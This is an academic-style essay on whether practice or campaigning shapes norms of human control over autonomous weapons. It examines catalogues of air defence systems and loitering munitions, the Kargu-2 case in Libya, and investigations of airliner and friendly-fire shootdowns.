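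Bloomfield puts *competitor entrepreneurs* and *creative resisters* between these two roles. Competitor entrepreneurs want change but disagree with other reformers about its content. Creative resisters concede a little to keep most of what they have. A government that endorses human oversight in a declaration but opposes any treaty may be a creative resister, or campaigners may have partly persuaded it, and the declaration alone is not enough to tell which.

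The roles of defender and challenger depend on the status quo, and a single vote can reverse them. Until 1982 Japan was defending whaling as an established practice. Then its opponents won the three-quarters majority they needed in the International Whaling Commission and imposed a moratorium. Japan has been the challenger ever since, and the three-quarters rule now protects Australia and other opponents of whaling.

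Whether campaigners are challenging or defending a norm depends on which norm about human control is entrenched. Bloomfield counts a norm as entrenched if states have followed it for long enough, even if no treaty contains it. If Bode is right that air defence has made a reduced human role normal, campaigners are the challengers, and armed forces can cite decades of precedent. If human control is still the accepted standard, campaigners are defending it and armed forces have to argue for an exception.

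Antipreneurs sometimes lose. Bloomfield relies here on the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who found that people seldom reconsider an established idea unless it fails catastrophically. Even then, they usually keep it if no credible alternative has its own supporters.

### Advice to the campaign against autonomous weapons

Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn against relying on the argument that these weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants, because the weapons would become acceptable under that argument once they could. Both are German political scientists. Sauer discloses in *Stepping back from the brink* that he belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which co-founded the campaign they advise, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

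The two later compared this campaign with successful ones against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. They looked at how campaigners framed the issue, whom they mobilised or pressured, and where they negotiated. They found little wrong with the mobilisation. By May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries and was briefing diplomats regularly.

Autonomous weapons were harder to frame than blinding weapons or mines. Anyone can grasp at once that blinding is cruel and that mines maim civilians. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and its degree can vary from one task to the next. It causes no characteristic injury, and an autonomous aircraft may look just like a remotely piloted one from the outside. The name "killer robots" attracts attention, but it also makes the subject sound like science fiction, which helps opponents call regulation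 premature. The campaign also had no government to lead it as Canada had led on mines, and only 30 states then supported a ban.

The two scholars advised campaigners to argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They preferred that the law require meaningful human control rather than ban a category of weapon that is so hard to define. They also wanted campaigners to stay in the CCW and lobby for majority votes, since the convention does not strictly require consensus.

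A duty suits the subject better than a ban, and the campaign had already begun to adopt the idea. But governments could still interpret "meaningful" to fit their existing practice. The argument from dignity is strongest against weapons that target people. Its implications are less clear for a battery built to shoot down missiles, although passengers may die if the battery's software mistakes their airliner for a missile. The comparison also has the weakness Bloomfield complains of, because both earlier campaigns succeeded. Without a failed campaign to compare them with, it is hard to know which features mattered, and the two scholars concede that they cannot rank the features.

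Practice theorists have also looked for a norm entrepreneur, though in a different forum. In *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) want a government or group of governments to lead a treaty process outside the CCW, if necessary without China, Russia and the United States.

### Routine and reasons

Supporters of the life cycle can use this advice against the practice-based account. They can argue that routine may explain why an arrangement lasts, but only argument explains why people come to think it right or wrong. Bloomfield recounts a case from the political scientist Wayne Sandholtz. Victorious armies had plundered conquered countries for centuries, and Napoleon's did so without much difficulty. After his defeat in 1815, his victims demanded their treasures back, and some wanted to plunder France in return. Britain successfully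 argued against plundering France, and states later prohibited plunder by treaty. Anyone who had studied only what armies repeatedly did would have expected more plunder. Britain's power helped to change the norm, but it does not by itself explain why Britain used it for this purpose.

The same objection applies to human control. Bode writes that the current norm, which accepts reduced control, is "not intentional". If nobody intended it, perhaps nobody ever thought it was right either. She also wants policymakers to replace it by making explicit ethical choices, which they can do only if deliberate argument can overcome decades of practice.

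Practice theorists reply that practice also involves value judgments. Bode and colleagues give the example of a target profile, the description of what a weapon should attack, such as a weight or a radar signature. A broad profile misses fewer real targets but matches more things that nobody meant to hit. An engineer who decides how broad to make it is judging which error is worse, and may never have to defend that judgment in public. So moral choices do enter weapons without a campaign or a vote. But this shows only that some engineers made a judgment, not that governments share it.

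Their better reply is that the theory explains little about the beginning of the life cycle. If entrepreneurs have to make something that seems natural seem wrong, it must have come to seem natural earlier. Perhaps earlier entrepreneurs had promoted it, but plunder was presumably acceptable before 1815 because armies had always done it, not because anyone had campaigned for it.

Practice may also influence which arguments succeed. Bode and Huelss warned in 2018 that the standards armed forces set in private could make new law harder to agree on. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that they have no good theory of why some arguments persuade people and others do not. If people are more easily persuaded of what fits their habits, researchers need to study practice to explain persuasion. Debate has also affected practice. Bode told Ruigrok that many states are now heavily invested in spelling out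 criteria for human control.

The theory that practice makes norms and the theory that campaigners make them are fairly compatible if practice sets the standard people start from and argument is needed to overturn it. They still conflict over whether governments already regard the reduced role of operators as proper or have merely tolerated it because nobody has made them defend it.

### Where the predictions differ

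Researchers can check the two accounts against each other on several points:

- If practice makes the norm, officers and officials will have approved of a reduced human role before diplomats discussed it, and later texts will describe what crews already do. If campaigners make it, public argument comes first and conduct changes afterwards. The age of the weapons does not settle this, since both accounts allow that the weapons came before the debate.
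- If campaigners are persuading governments, their vocabulary, such as "meaningful human control" and "dignity", should spread through official texts. The practice-based account suggests that the words of engineers and officers will prevail, such as "human-machine interaction" and "reaction time".
- Negotiators who regard existing practice as proper will exempt weapons already in service from new rules and may cite them as models. Negotiators whom campaigners have persuaded will judge old weapons by the new standard, as they did with landmines. An exemption that they grant reluctantly, to win a signature, fits either account.
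- When a crew shoots down an airliner by mistake, a military that considers reduced control proper will adjust the software or the training and leave the operator's role as it was. On the rival account, campaigners can use the disaster to win a larger human role. Since Bloomfield expects only catastrophic failures to have this effect, a minor accident without reform is weak evidence.
- If practice has made reduced control seem normal, officials will mostly pass over it in silence. If campaigners have made human control the standard, officials who fall short of it will offer excuses, and those who reject it will defend reduced control openly. Silence alone proves little, since internalised norms also go undiscussed.

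## Catalogues of weapons in service

If practice set a standard of human control before diplomats discussed one, many armed forces must have long operated weapons that leave people little to do. To show that they have, Bode and the political scientist Tom Watts compiled two catalogues, one of air defence systems and one of loitering munitions. They used open sources such as manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries' fact sheets, the trade press and older databases.

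The databases that preceded Bode and Watts's first catalogue covered more weapons in less detail. By 2017 Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had a dataset of 381 weapons, 56 of them for air defence. Heather Roff had coded 284 weapons from the five largest arms exporters for 18 capabilities, including homing and target identification. Bode and Watts's catalogue covers only 28 air defence systems and describes in words what each does automatically.

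### Twenty-eight air defence systems

Bode and Watts chose the 28 systems to cover every range, all the leading developers of autonomous weapons, and the period from the 1970s to the present. They included the Phalanx and Iron Dome, which campaigners had called unproblematic, along with types that had shot down airliners. Eleven of the systems are close-in weapons, the last line of defence for a ship or base, with a range of around 15 kilometres. Another eleven protect a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. The United States and Russia make 12 of the 28. Bode and Watts left out a few systems, such as Russia's A-135, because too little about them is public. Because the sample is not random, nobody can calculate from it what share of the world's air defence is automated, and types with bad records are probably over-represented.

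Each system's entry lists its users, history, upgrades, range and targets, and what others had reported about its automation. The rough proxies for human control are the system's response time in automatic mode, from detecting a target to engaging it, and the number of targets it can track and engage at once. These proxies were chosen partly because the data were available, but even these data have gaps for many systems.

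Engagements follow much the same sequence across the systems. Once the radar has detected an object, a computer compares its speed and course with the zones in which the crew may fire and, on some systems, checks for a signal identifying a friendly aircraft. If there are several threats, the software ranks them. In manual mode, an operator then authorises the launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its criteria, while the operator supervises and can, in principle, abort. People still set the criteria and zones beforehand and decide when to switch to automatic.

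The operator's role varies between systems. The designers of India's ballistic missile defence have described it as so automated that a person may be needed only to abort an interception. Russia's S-400 has an estimated response time of nine to ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets simultaneously. Five of the close-in systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the French Crotale, reportedly respond in around six seconds. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target and, if necessary, call off the attack in such a short time.

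It can be hard to tell from published descriptions what a weapon's operator may do, as with the Crotale, in service since 1978. Bode classes its operator as on the loop, with a time-limited override. According to a trade website she quotes, the designers automated all detection and tracking decisions to shorten reaction times, while the operator keeps an "option of overriding the sensor automatically selected by the operational software". Read literally, this means the operator can change which sensor follows the target, for example by switching from the radar to a camera. The operator may also be able to stop a launch, but the quoted sentence does not cover this.

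A later upgrade to the Crotale gave its operators more information about possible targets. Its manufacturer, Thales, says that radar shows only that something is flying, whereas the system's infrared camera shows whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, and even whether an aircraft is Finnish or Russian. Bode and Watts cite this as a benefit of keeping people in the loop. Modernisation therefore does not always reduce the operator's role, though they think the general trend has been towards less control in some targeting decisions.

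Automation in air defence is no longer limited to a few advanced militaries, though its exact extent is uncertain. The usual figure for the spread of air defence systems, 89 states, is a 2017 SIPRI estimate that Bode was still using in 2025. It counts states that own any air defence system, including those that may never have switched one to automatic. At least 60 states have operated one or more of the 28 systems in the catalogue. For close-in weapons on warships, Bode and Watts cite an estimate of 2,000 systems in more than 45 states. By 2017 the makers of the Phalanx had built over 850 for more than twenty states. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* estimates that autonomous control systems operate tens of thousands of surface-to-air weapons around the world.

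### The seconds before impact

Anti-aircraft gunners in the Second World War still followed enemy planes by hand, although the US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight corrected their aim for the distance a plane would travel before the shells arrived. After the war, the American military built SAGE, a computer network for continental air defence. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) says that SAGE's operators at first ordered the defences to engage, but that the system could later send updates to the weapons without a person in between. In 1956, the US Navy began work on a smaller version to control the air defence of its fleets.

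Faster aircraft and missiles left less and less time to make a decision. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles that flew low over the water. Navies concluded that their existing defences reacted too slowly, and the Phalanx, the Crotale and the Russian AK-630M all entered service between 1978 and 1980.

A rough calculation shows the problem. A radar cannot see beyond the horizon, so a missile that skims the waves stays hidden until it is fairly close. If the antenna is *h₁* metres above the sea and the missile *h₂* metres, the radar can detect the missile at a distance of at most about

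4.12 × (√*h₁* + √*h₂*) kilometres.

With the antenna at 20 metres and the missile at 5, this comes to 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or roughly 27.6 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, would take 92 seconds to cover that distance and hit the ship. At 700 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, it would take 39 seconds.

The crew cannot use all of that time. Suppose that a gun must hit the missile at least 1.5 kilometres away so that the wreckage does not reach the ship, that the shells take 1.5 seconds to get there, and that the system needs six seconds to respond. If an officer has to give the order to fire, the time left for the decision is

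(*d* − 1.5) / *v* − 7.5 seconds,

where *d* is the distance in kilometres at which the radar first detects the missile and *v* is the missile's speed in kilometres per second. Radar reflections from the waves may hide a small missile for longer, so the table also shows what happens if the radar picks it up only at 10 kilometres. The last row is for a slow drone with a propeller. All the inputs are round numbers for illustration.

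| Attacker | Detected at 27.6 km: time to impact | Time to decide | Detected at 10 km: time to impact | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic missile (700 m/s) | 39 s | 30 s | 14 s | 5 s |
| Subsonic missile (300 m/s) | 92 s | 80 s | 33 s | 21 s |
| Slow drone (50 m/s) | 552 s | 515 s | 200 s | 163 s |

In five seconds, an officer can do little more than accept what the screen shows. Even 80 seconds may be too short if several missiles arrive together, because the crew must divide the time among them. Bode and Watts call the demand for speed a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the perceived need for faster reactions keeps producing more automation. That may describe the long competition between missiles and defences, but a captain facing a supersonic missile cannot avoid the need for speed.

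The calculation also affects how to read the six-second response times, which measure how fast the machine can act, not how long a person has to decide. A faster machine can even give the officer longer to decide, because she can commit later. In manual mode she can use that time to check the track, but in automatic mode the system may fire as soon as the target meets its criteria. A short response time is therefore good evidence that a weapon can exclude human judgment, but it does not reliably show that its crew has no time for any.

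An officer has more than two and a half minutes to respond to the slow drone, even if the radar detects it late. Data on how crews treat such slow targets would therefore help show whether necessity alone keeps the operator's role small. The air defence catalogue has none, because Bode and Watts recorded what the systems can do, not which mode crews choose against which target.

### Weapons that search for a target

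Air defence has features that make it comparatively easy to control. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, lists several for older systems with autonomous functions. The user knows roughly where the weapon will apply force, is in the same place as the weapon and can switch it off if the situation changes. The targets are munitions in the sky, which are simple enough that the user is likely to understand what might trigger an attack. PAX worries more about recent weapons that lack these features.

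Loitering munitions fly far from their users, and some attack vehicles or people on the ground. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes 24 models, and the accompanying study, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), reports that at least 16 states have acquired loitering munitions. Bode's 2025 policy note puts the figure at at least 15 militaries. The 24 models include some from long-established producers, such as Israel, China and the United States, some from newer producers, such as Poland and Taiwan, and some that recent wars had made well known.

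The oldest is the Israeli Harpy, from the 1980s and 1990s. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises a communication range of 200 kilometres and an endurance of nine hours. Before launch, the operator chooses an area and the radio frequencies of the enemy radars to destroy. The Harpy flies there and circles until its sensor picks up a matching signal, then dives at the source. If the enemy switches the radar off, the Harpy can break off and resume its search.

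The operator has decided to destroy radars of a certain kind, within a certain area and period, without knowing which radar the Harpy will hit or when. The Harpy is designed this way because air defence crews that expect an attack keep their radars off and move them around. The operator has to rely on the whole area remaining suitable for such an attack, but in nine hours a mobile radar can drive from an empty field into a village. The campaign group Article 36 argues that a larger area and a longer flight make the attack less predictable and reduce people's control over it.

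The same company's Harop, unveiled in 2009, carries a camera and sends pictures back. Bode and Watts identify four ways its operator can exercise control: choosing the area where it will wait, redirecting it in flight, inspecting the target on video before authorising the attack, and aborting if, for example, a civilian appears. The makers of most newer models, some of which weigh only about 10 kilograms and fit in a soldier's pack, likewise say that a person must approve each strike. The Harpy itself gained a data link for remote targeting in the early 2000s.

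If the advertising is accurate, the early loitering munition could attack without approval and most later ones require it, which is the opposite of a steady decline in human control. Bode and Watts do not deny this, but they argue that control can still be more nominal than meaningful, because an operator may depend on the sensors and software to find the target and may have little time to check it. The Polish manufacturer WB Group claims that a single operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once in a coordinated attack. An operator who has to approve ten strikes in quick succession can hardly give each the attention that the Harop's four points of control would allow.

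Many of these weapons could also operate more autonomously than their makers officially have them do. They already carry technology that identifies, tracks and selects targets, so little more than a software setting may keep them dependent on human approval. Officials of AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade, have said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". Jamming gives armed forces a reason to use such abilities, because a munition that still needs approval cannot attack once it loses contact with its operator. In Ukraine, some drones reportedly keep following a target chosen by a person if the link fails in the last seconds of flight.

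In an ICRC blog post, Bode and Watts (2023) argue that loitering munitions already set problematic precedents for human control. The strength of such a precedent depends on how the weapon has been used. If a weapon can attack without approval but has never done so, it sets a precedent for building such weapons, but a much weaker one for using them that way.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claimed use of such an ability involves the Kargu-2, a small Turkish munition with four rotors. In 2021 a panel of experts that monitors Libya for the UN Security Council called it a lethal autonomous weapon. According to Bode's summary, the panel argued that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it in March 2020 to attack militias without human supervision.

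The panel itself was less definite. It said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, and that such weapons and ordinary armed drones had pursued retreating forces. It did not describe a particular strike in which a Kargu-2 found its own target, or identify anyone killed in such a strike.

The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully performs the Kargu's missions, in line with what it called the "Man-in-the-Loop principle". But before the UN report, STM had advertised the weapon as having "both autonomous and manual modes" and as using image processing and deep learning, in which software learns to recognise patterns from examples. A defence news site had also mentioned the possible addition of facial recognition.

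It is still unknown which mode the Libyan forces used, whether a person approved any of the strikes, and what STM meant by an autonomous mode. In this industry, "autonomous" can describe flying as well as choosing targets. AeroVironment's marketing chief, for instance, used the word for a system in which an operator points the camera at something while the onboard computer flies the aircraft and keeps it in position. The Kargu-2 may have had a mode of this kind, or it may have been able to attack without approval. It is hard to see what evidence could settle the matter now, because a wrecked munition looks the same whether or not a person approved the strike, and only the users are likely to have records.

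STM's change of tone is better evidence about norms than the strikes are. After the UN panel alleged that the weapon had attacked by itself, STM said a human was in charge, rather than defending such attacks as normal military practice. If an unwritten norm had already made human approval unnecessary, STM would have had less reason to say this. The company may only have feared regulation or bad publicity, without caring who approves a strike, but even then it expected its customers or their governments to object to attacks without human approval.

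### Capability, advertising and use

Bode and Watts call their air defence entries indicative, not definite, because they had not operated the systems or watched them in tests. They also acknowledge that states and companies define autonomy differently, that information about Chinese systems is often vague, and that militaries and manufacturers rarely publish failed tests. They quote evidence to a British parliamentary committee that defence companies exaggerate autonomy when they market a product and play it down when the UN asks. The Kargu-2 fits that description well. A researcher who relied only on STM's 2018 advertising would classify the weapon differently from one who relied only on its 2021 statement.

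Even an accurate description of a weapon would leave out how armed forces use it. Commanders issue rules of engagement to set when and how their forces may use particular weapons. These rules are often secret and may change within days. Bode and Watts acknowledge that air defence systems may have automatic abilities that their users do not employ. One example is the Phalanx, which British military doctrine described as able, in automatic mode, to destroy incoming rockets by itself within very limited parameters. Yet Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the defence ministry in 2014, told Parliament that a human had to authorise the release of weapons even with the Phalanx. If he was right, British rules required human authorisation even though the gun could fire automatically.

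The same caution applies to loitering munitions. Bode and Watts report that the ICRC regards the Harpy as an autonomous weapon, but that it is unclear whether anyone has used it as one. They found references to AI for only two of the 24 models they studied, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. One of their main findings is the lack of data on how people operate these weapons, and they urge governments to publish more, including details of operators' training.

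The largest gap in the argument is the step from use to acceptance. In the air defence study, Bode and Watts conclude that states have implicitly accepted a compromised human role, because they have known for years how badly automation can affect operators and have kept adding more of it. Continuing despite a known defect is better evidence of acceptance than repeated use alone, but it can also reflect a lack of alternatives. A navy may dislike what a system does to its operators but keep it because it fears missiles more.

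In their loitering munitions study, Bode and Watts urge governments to preserve and reinforce the "current standard of real-time, direct human assessment" when armed forces choose their targets. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion about air defence, because states cannot preserve a standard that practice has already replaced. The two positions are compatible if governments still expect a person to approve each strike but have come to accept hasty or ill-informed approval. This claim is narrower and more plausible than the claim that a reduced human role has become normal. To support it, researchers would need to know how carefully operators assess targets and what their superiors think is careful enough, and sales brochures don't include that information.

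### Control before the operator's decision

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof objects to judging human control mainly by what happens at the console, because an attack comes at the end of a long process in which commanders set objectives, analysts study possible targets, lawyers review them and planners choose weapons. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb through thick cloud may never see the target, but it would be odd to say that no human controlled the attack. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of researchers, also looks for control in the contributions of several people at different stages.

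On this view, a catalogue that focuses on response times and vetoes understates human control. Before a ship's gun fires automatically, engineers have defined what counts as a missile, officers have used civilian flight paths to mark out zones, and a captain has decided that the danger justifies switching it on. They may have had days to think, while the operator has only seconds. A navy that moved judgment from the operator to the planners might have given up less control than it seems, and might even have improved its decisions.

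Bode and Watts agree that people at earlier stages also exercise control, but reply that control at the moment of use is still decisive, since limits on where and how a system may operate can fail, as several air defence accidents show. Planners can mark a corridor for airliners, but they cannot know when one will stray from it. If the software then misidentifies the airliner as a missile, the operator is the last person who can notice the error. In the conditions that Bode and Watts describe, she may be unable to do so, and she may get the blame for a failure that designers and commanders built into the system.

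The reply makes a good point about what planning cannot do, but it does not establish that human-machine interaction should always outweigh the rest. Earlier limits sometimes fail, but a better-informed operator would not necessarily fail less often. For a gun in an empty sea, the limits on area and target may provide nearly all the control needed. For a munition that searches a populated area for hours, the planners' information goes out of date, and someone has to look again before it strikes. The operator's relative importance probably depends on how much can change between planning and attack.

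Ekelhof's view can also make the loss of control look worse. If people exercise control throughout the targeting process, software can weaken it at any stage. Decision-support systems, for example, can weaken it by influencing which targets planners consider. An attentive operator cannot fully make up for a target list that nobody has checked. To learn whether practice has reduced human control, researchers would have to follow the whole process, but catalogues of finished weapons cover only its last part.

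### Practices meant to strengthen human judgment

Bode's later work takes a similarly broad view. In *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up*, Nadibaidze (2025), with Bode and the rest of the AutoPractices project, maps practices that could preserve human judgment in military AI across nine stages of a system's life, from before development to its review or retirement. The project involved 47 experts, including lawyers, engineers, campaigners and current and former military personnel. The team surveyed and interviewed participants between October 2024 and March 2025, then grouped their suggestions under eight themes.

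The participants wanted people to have more than a veto or nominal approval. They said designers should let users compare a system's output with other intelligence, and operators should practise questioning the output and switching the system off. One participant proposed contracts that would let a military demand changes at no extra cost if a system's performance drifted in a way that reduced human control. Others called for an organisation in which people can report mistakes freely, for new tests after software updates, and for "tactical patience", meaning a deliberately slower pace.

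The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that practices can produce high-quality human involvement as well as nominal involvement. Bode's theory had always allowed for this. For example, an engineer could raise the standard by designing a screen that shows why the software is uncertain. The final version appeared in January 2026 after two workshops with participants, who by then numbered 49.

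The map is much weaker evidence than the catalogues. The team asked people what ought to happen and did not observe any armed force doing it, so in Bode's terms the map consists of sayings about doings. The survey defined human agency in advance and asked which activities would ensure it, so respondents were unlikely to answer that a smaller human role is acceptable. Like norm entrepreneurs, the team invited sympathetic experts, agreed on a standard with them and now hopes to persuade militaries to adopt it. The weapons themselves are better evidence that practice can raise the standard. Israel Aerospace Industries gave the Harop's operator a view of the target that the original Harpy's operator did not have, although no treaty required it.

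One answer in the map deserves more attention than the project gives it. A participant supported limits on speed, so that people have time to assess a system and override it, but made an exception for situations that are "absolutely time critical (e.g. defence against incoming fast-moving threat)". The team had asked this expert how to strengthen human agency, and the expert accepted that air defence may require less of it. Bode and Watts have to infer this attitude from sales and upgrades, but here a participant stated it directly. However, it comes from one person, and the exception depends on speed. It would cover the supersonic missile that leaves five seconds to decide, but not the drone that leaves 163 seconds.

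## Investigations of air defence failures

When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators reconstruct what the screens showed, who checked them and how many seconds passed. Their reports show how people used a system on a particular day, which catalogues of weapons do not. Bode and Watts rely on four sets of failures: the American shootdown of Iran Air 655 in 1988, two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the destruction of Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. They argue that the crews faced much the same difficulties each time, and that armed forces learned of these difficulties but did not reconsider how much they leave to machines. The second claim bears more directly on norms, because an accident alone shows only that a practice is dangerous.

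### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many ships and aircraft at once. Its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

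Aegis tracked the airliner's movements correctly. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the system had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. It could not identify aircraft types and had not been advertised as able to. The F-14 label came from an operator who once picked up an identification code that Iranian F-14s had been using. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had pointed his equipment at the area around Bandar Abbas and its range setting did not follow the airliner.

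As the airliner came closer, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed these reports on without checking his own display. Just over seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire, but the captain, Will Rogers, was occupied with the gunboats for most of that time. He had already declined a request to fire at 20 miles. General George Crist, the regional commander, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Crist thought that the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, since the aircraft was still closing on the ship and had not answered any warnings.

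Investigators could not fully explain the false reports. One suggestion was "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that does not fit. Bode and Watts point instead to the system's design. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number without the captain noticing, and the old number now belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number could have seen that aircraft descending and mistaken it for the airliner. Stress would affect a crew using any equipment, whereas the change of number is a fault in how the system kept its users informed.

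A nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had no Aegis but received the same data through a link. Its captain correctly judged that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. He had an easier task because the *Sides* was not in the gunfight, so his decision is only weak evidence that the simpler ship left its crew with better judgment.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires at aircraft and missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify each object and show the result as an icon on a screen, and the system sends coded radio queries that friendly aircraft should answer. Like other air defence systems, it can wait for an operator's approval before firing or, in automatic mode, fire unless an operator stops it.

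The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery was following its rules for self-defence and that the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment had contributed. According to the British inquiry, the classification criteria were also very broad, covering the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, although Patriot only needed to recognise those that Iraq might have.

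According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led a study of the shootdowns. The difference matters because the battery was operating on its own, and a minute might have been enough to ask another unit about the aircraft, if the radio link worked, while ten seconds would not have been.

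According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), commanders then tried to restore a human decision by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the Patriot system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them to prepare, but in automatic mode his order had the effect of an order to fire. The interceptor's seeker, searching for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

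Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The safeguard had given him control over the launch, but he did not understand what his order would do. An observer who only asked whether a human had to act before the weapon fired would have counted this engagement as human-controlled.

### Malaysia Airlines 17 and Ukraine International Airlines 752

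Less is known about the two later cases. Bode and Watts, writing in early 2021, relied heavily on news reports and outside experts for their account of what happened at the controls.

A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. International investigators concluded that the launcher came from Russia and fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists. A Buk battery normally has a separate search radar and a command vehicle, but this launcher was apparently working without either. Its crew would have seen a target at about 33,000 feet, with no link to civilian air traffic control to help identify it. They probably thought it was a Ukrainian military transport. Nobody has established which mode they used, how long they took, or exactly how much training they had.

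An Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq. The crew launched two missiles from a Tor-M1, a short-range system mounted on a vehicle, and all 176 people on the plane died. According to Amir Ali Hajizadeh, a commander in the Revolutionary Guards, headquarters had repeatedly warned the crew that cruise missiles were coming, and the operator mistook the airliner for one. Hajizadeh said the operator tried to get permission to fire but could not get through, and then had about ten seconds to decide. His account needs some caution because he was defending his own force, though it does not make that force look good.

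The Tor-M1 can engage targets automatically, but Bode and Watts think a person was probably in control of this one, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have classified it as one. If they are right, the misidentification came from the operator, who had no general picture of the air traffic and had been told to expect an attack.

### How far the difficulties recur

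Three of the difficulties Bode and Watts identify are especially important: operators lose awareness when they have little to do but watch, they cannot question a system they do not understand, and they have too little time. Hawley's work on Patriot provides most of the detail about the first two.

His study began when Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers this unreasonable to expect. People are poor at watching a process that almost always works, and after a long time away from direct control, they are slower both to notice a problem and to take over. Training had made matters worse, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Officers had trained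 mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, so some of the skills needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

Crews also lacked the knowledge to question the system's output. According to Hawley, Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without properly examining whether people could perform them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training did not cover this.

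The three difficulties do not appear equally in every case:

| Case | Was the machine's information wrong? | Lost awareness through passive watching? | Unable to question the system? | Too little time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Not about altitude; possible stray identification signal | No, the crew had too much to do | Partly, because of confusing displays | Yes |
| Tornado | Yes, it classified an aircraft as a missile | Yes, on Hawley's account | Yes | Yes |
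| F/A-18 | Yes, it showed a missile that did not exist | Possibly, though the first shootdown had put commanders on guard | Yes, the director misjudged the effect of his order | Probably |
| Malaysia Airlines 17 | Unknown | No evidence | No evidence; the crew lacked outside information | Unknown |
| Ukraine International 752 | Unknown | Unlikely, the crew was on high alert | Unclear | Yes |

Only the Tornado case clearly has all three. The crew of the *Vincennes* would have done better to trust the machine's altitude reading than one another. Malaysia Airlines 17 is the weakest case for blaming automation, because the launcher seems to have lacked equipment that might have helped its crew. The clearest similarity among the cases is that people expecting an attack had too little information about an aircraft, which can happen with any weapon.

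Bode and Watts regard their cases as representative of others, including Korean Air Lines 007 in 1983. But a Soviet fighter pilot shot down that airliner, so it is a poor example of how automated air defence affects its operators. Pilots also sometimes misidentify their own side, as when two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. The War Zone's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* reports that investigators found many human and technical failures. To show that automation makes such errors more common, researchers would need to compare how often they happen with and without it.

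A sample of wrongful shootdowns also omits cases where an operator corrected the software, which rarely lead to a public inquiry, and cases where a crew should have fired but did not. In May 1987 the captain of the frigate USS *Stark* knew an Iraqi aircraft was approaching and decided not to engage it. The aircraft hit his ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The United States then gave captains in the Gulf more freedom to fire first, which was one of the pressures on Rogers fourteen months after the attack.

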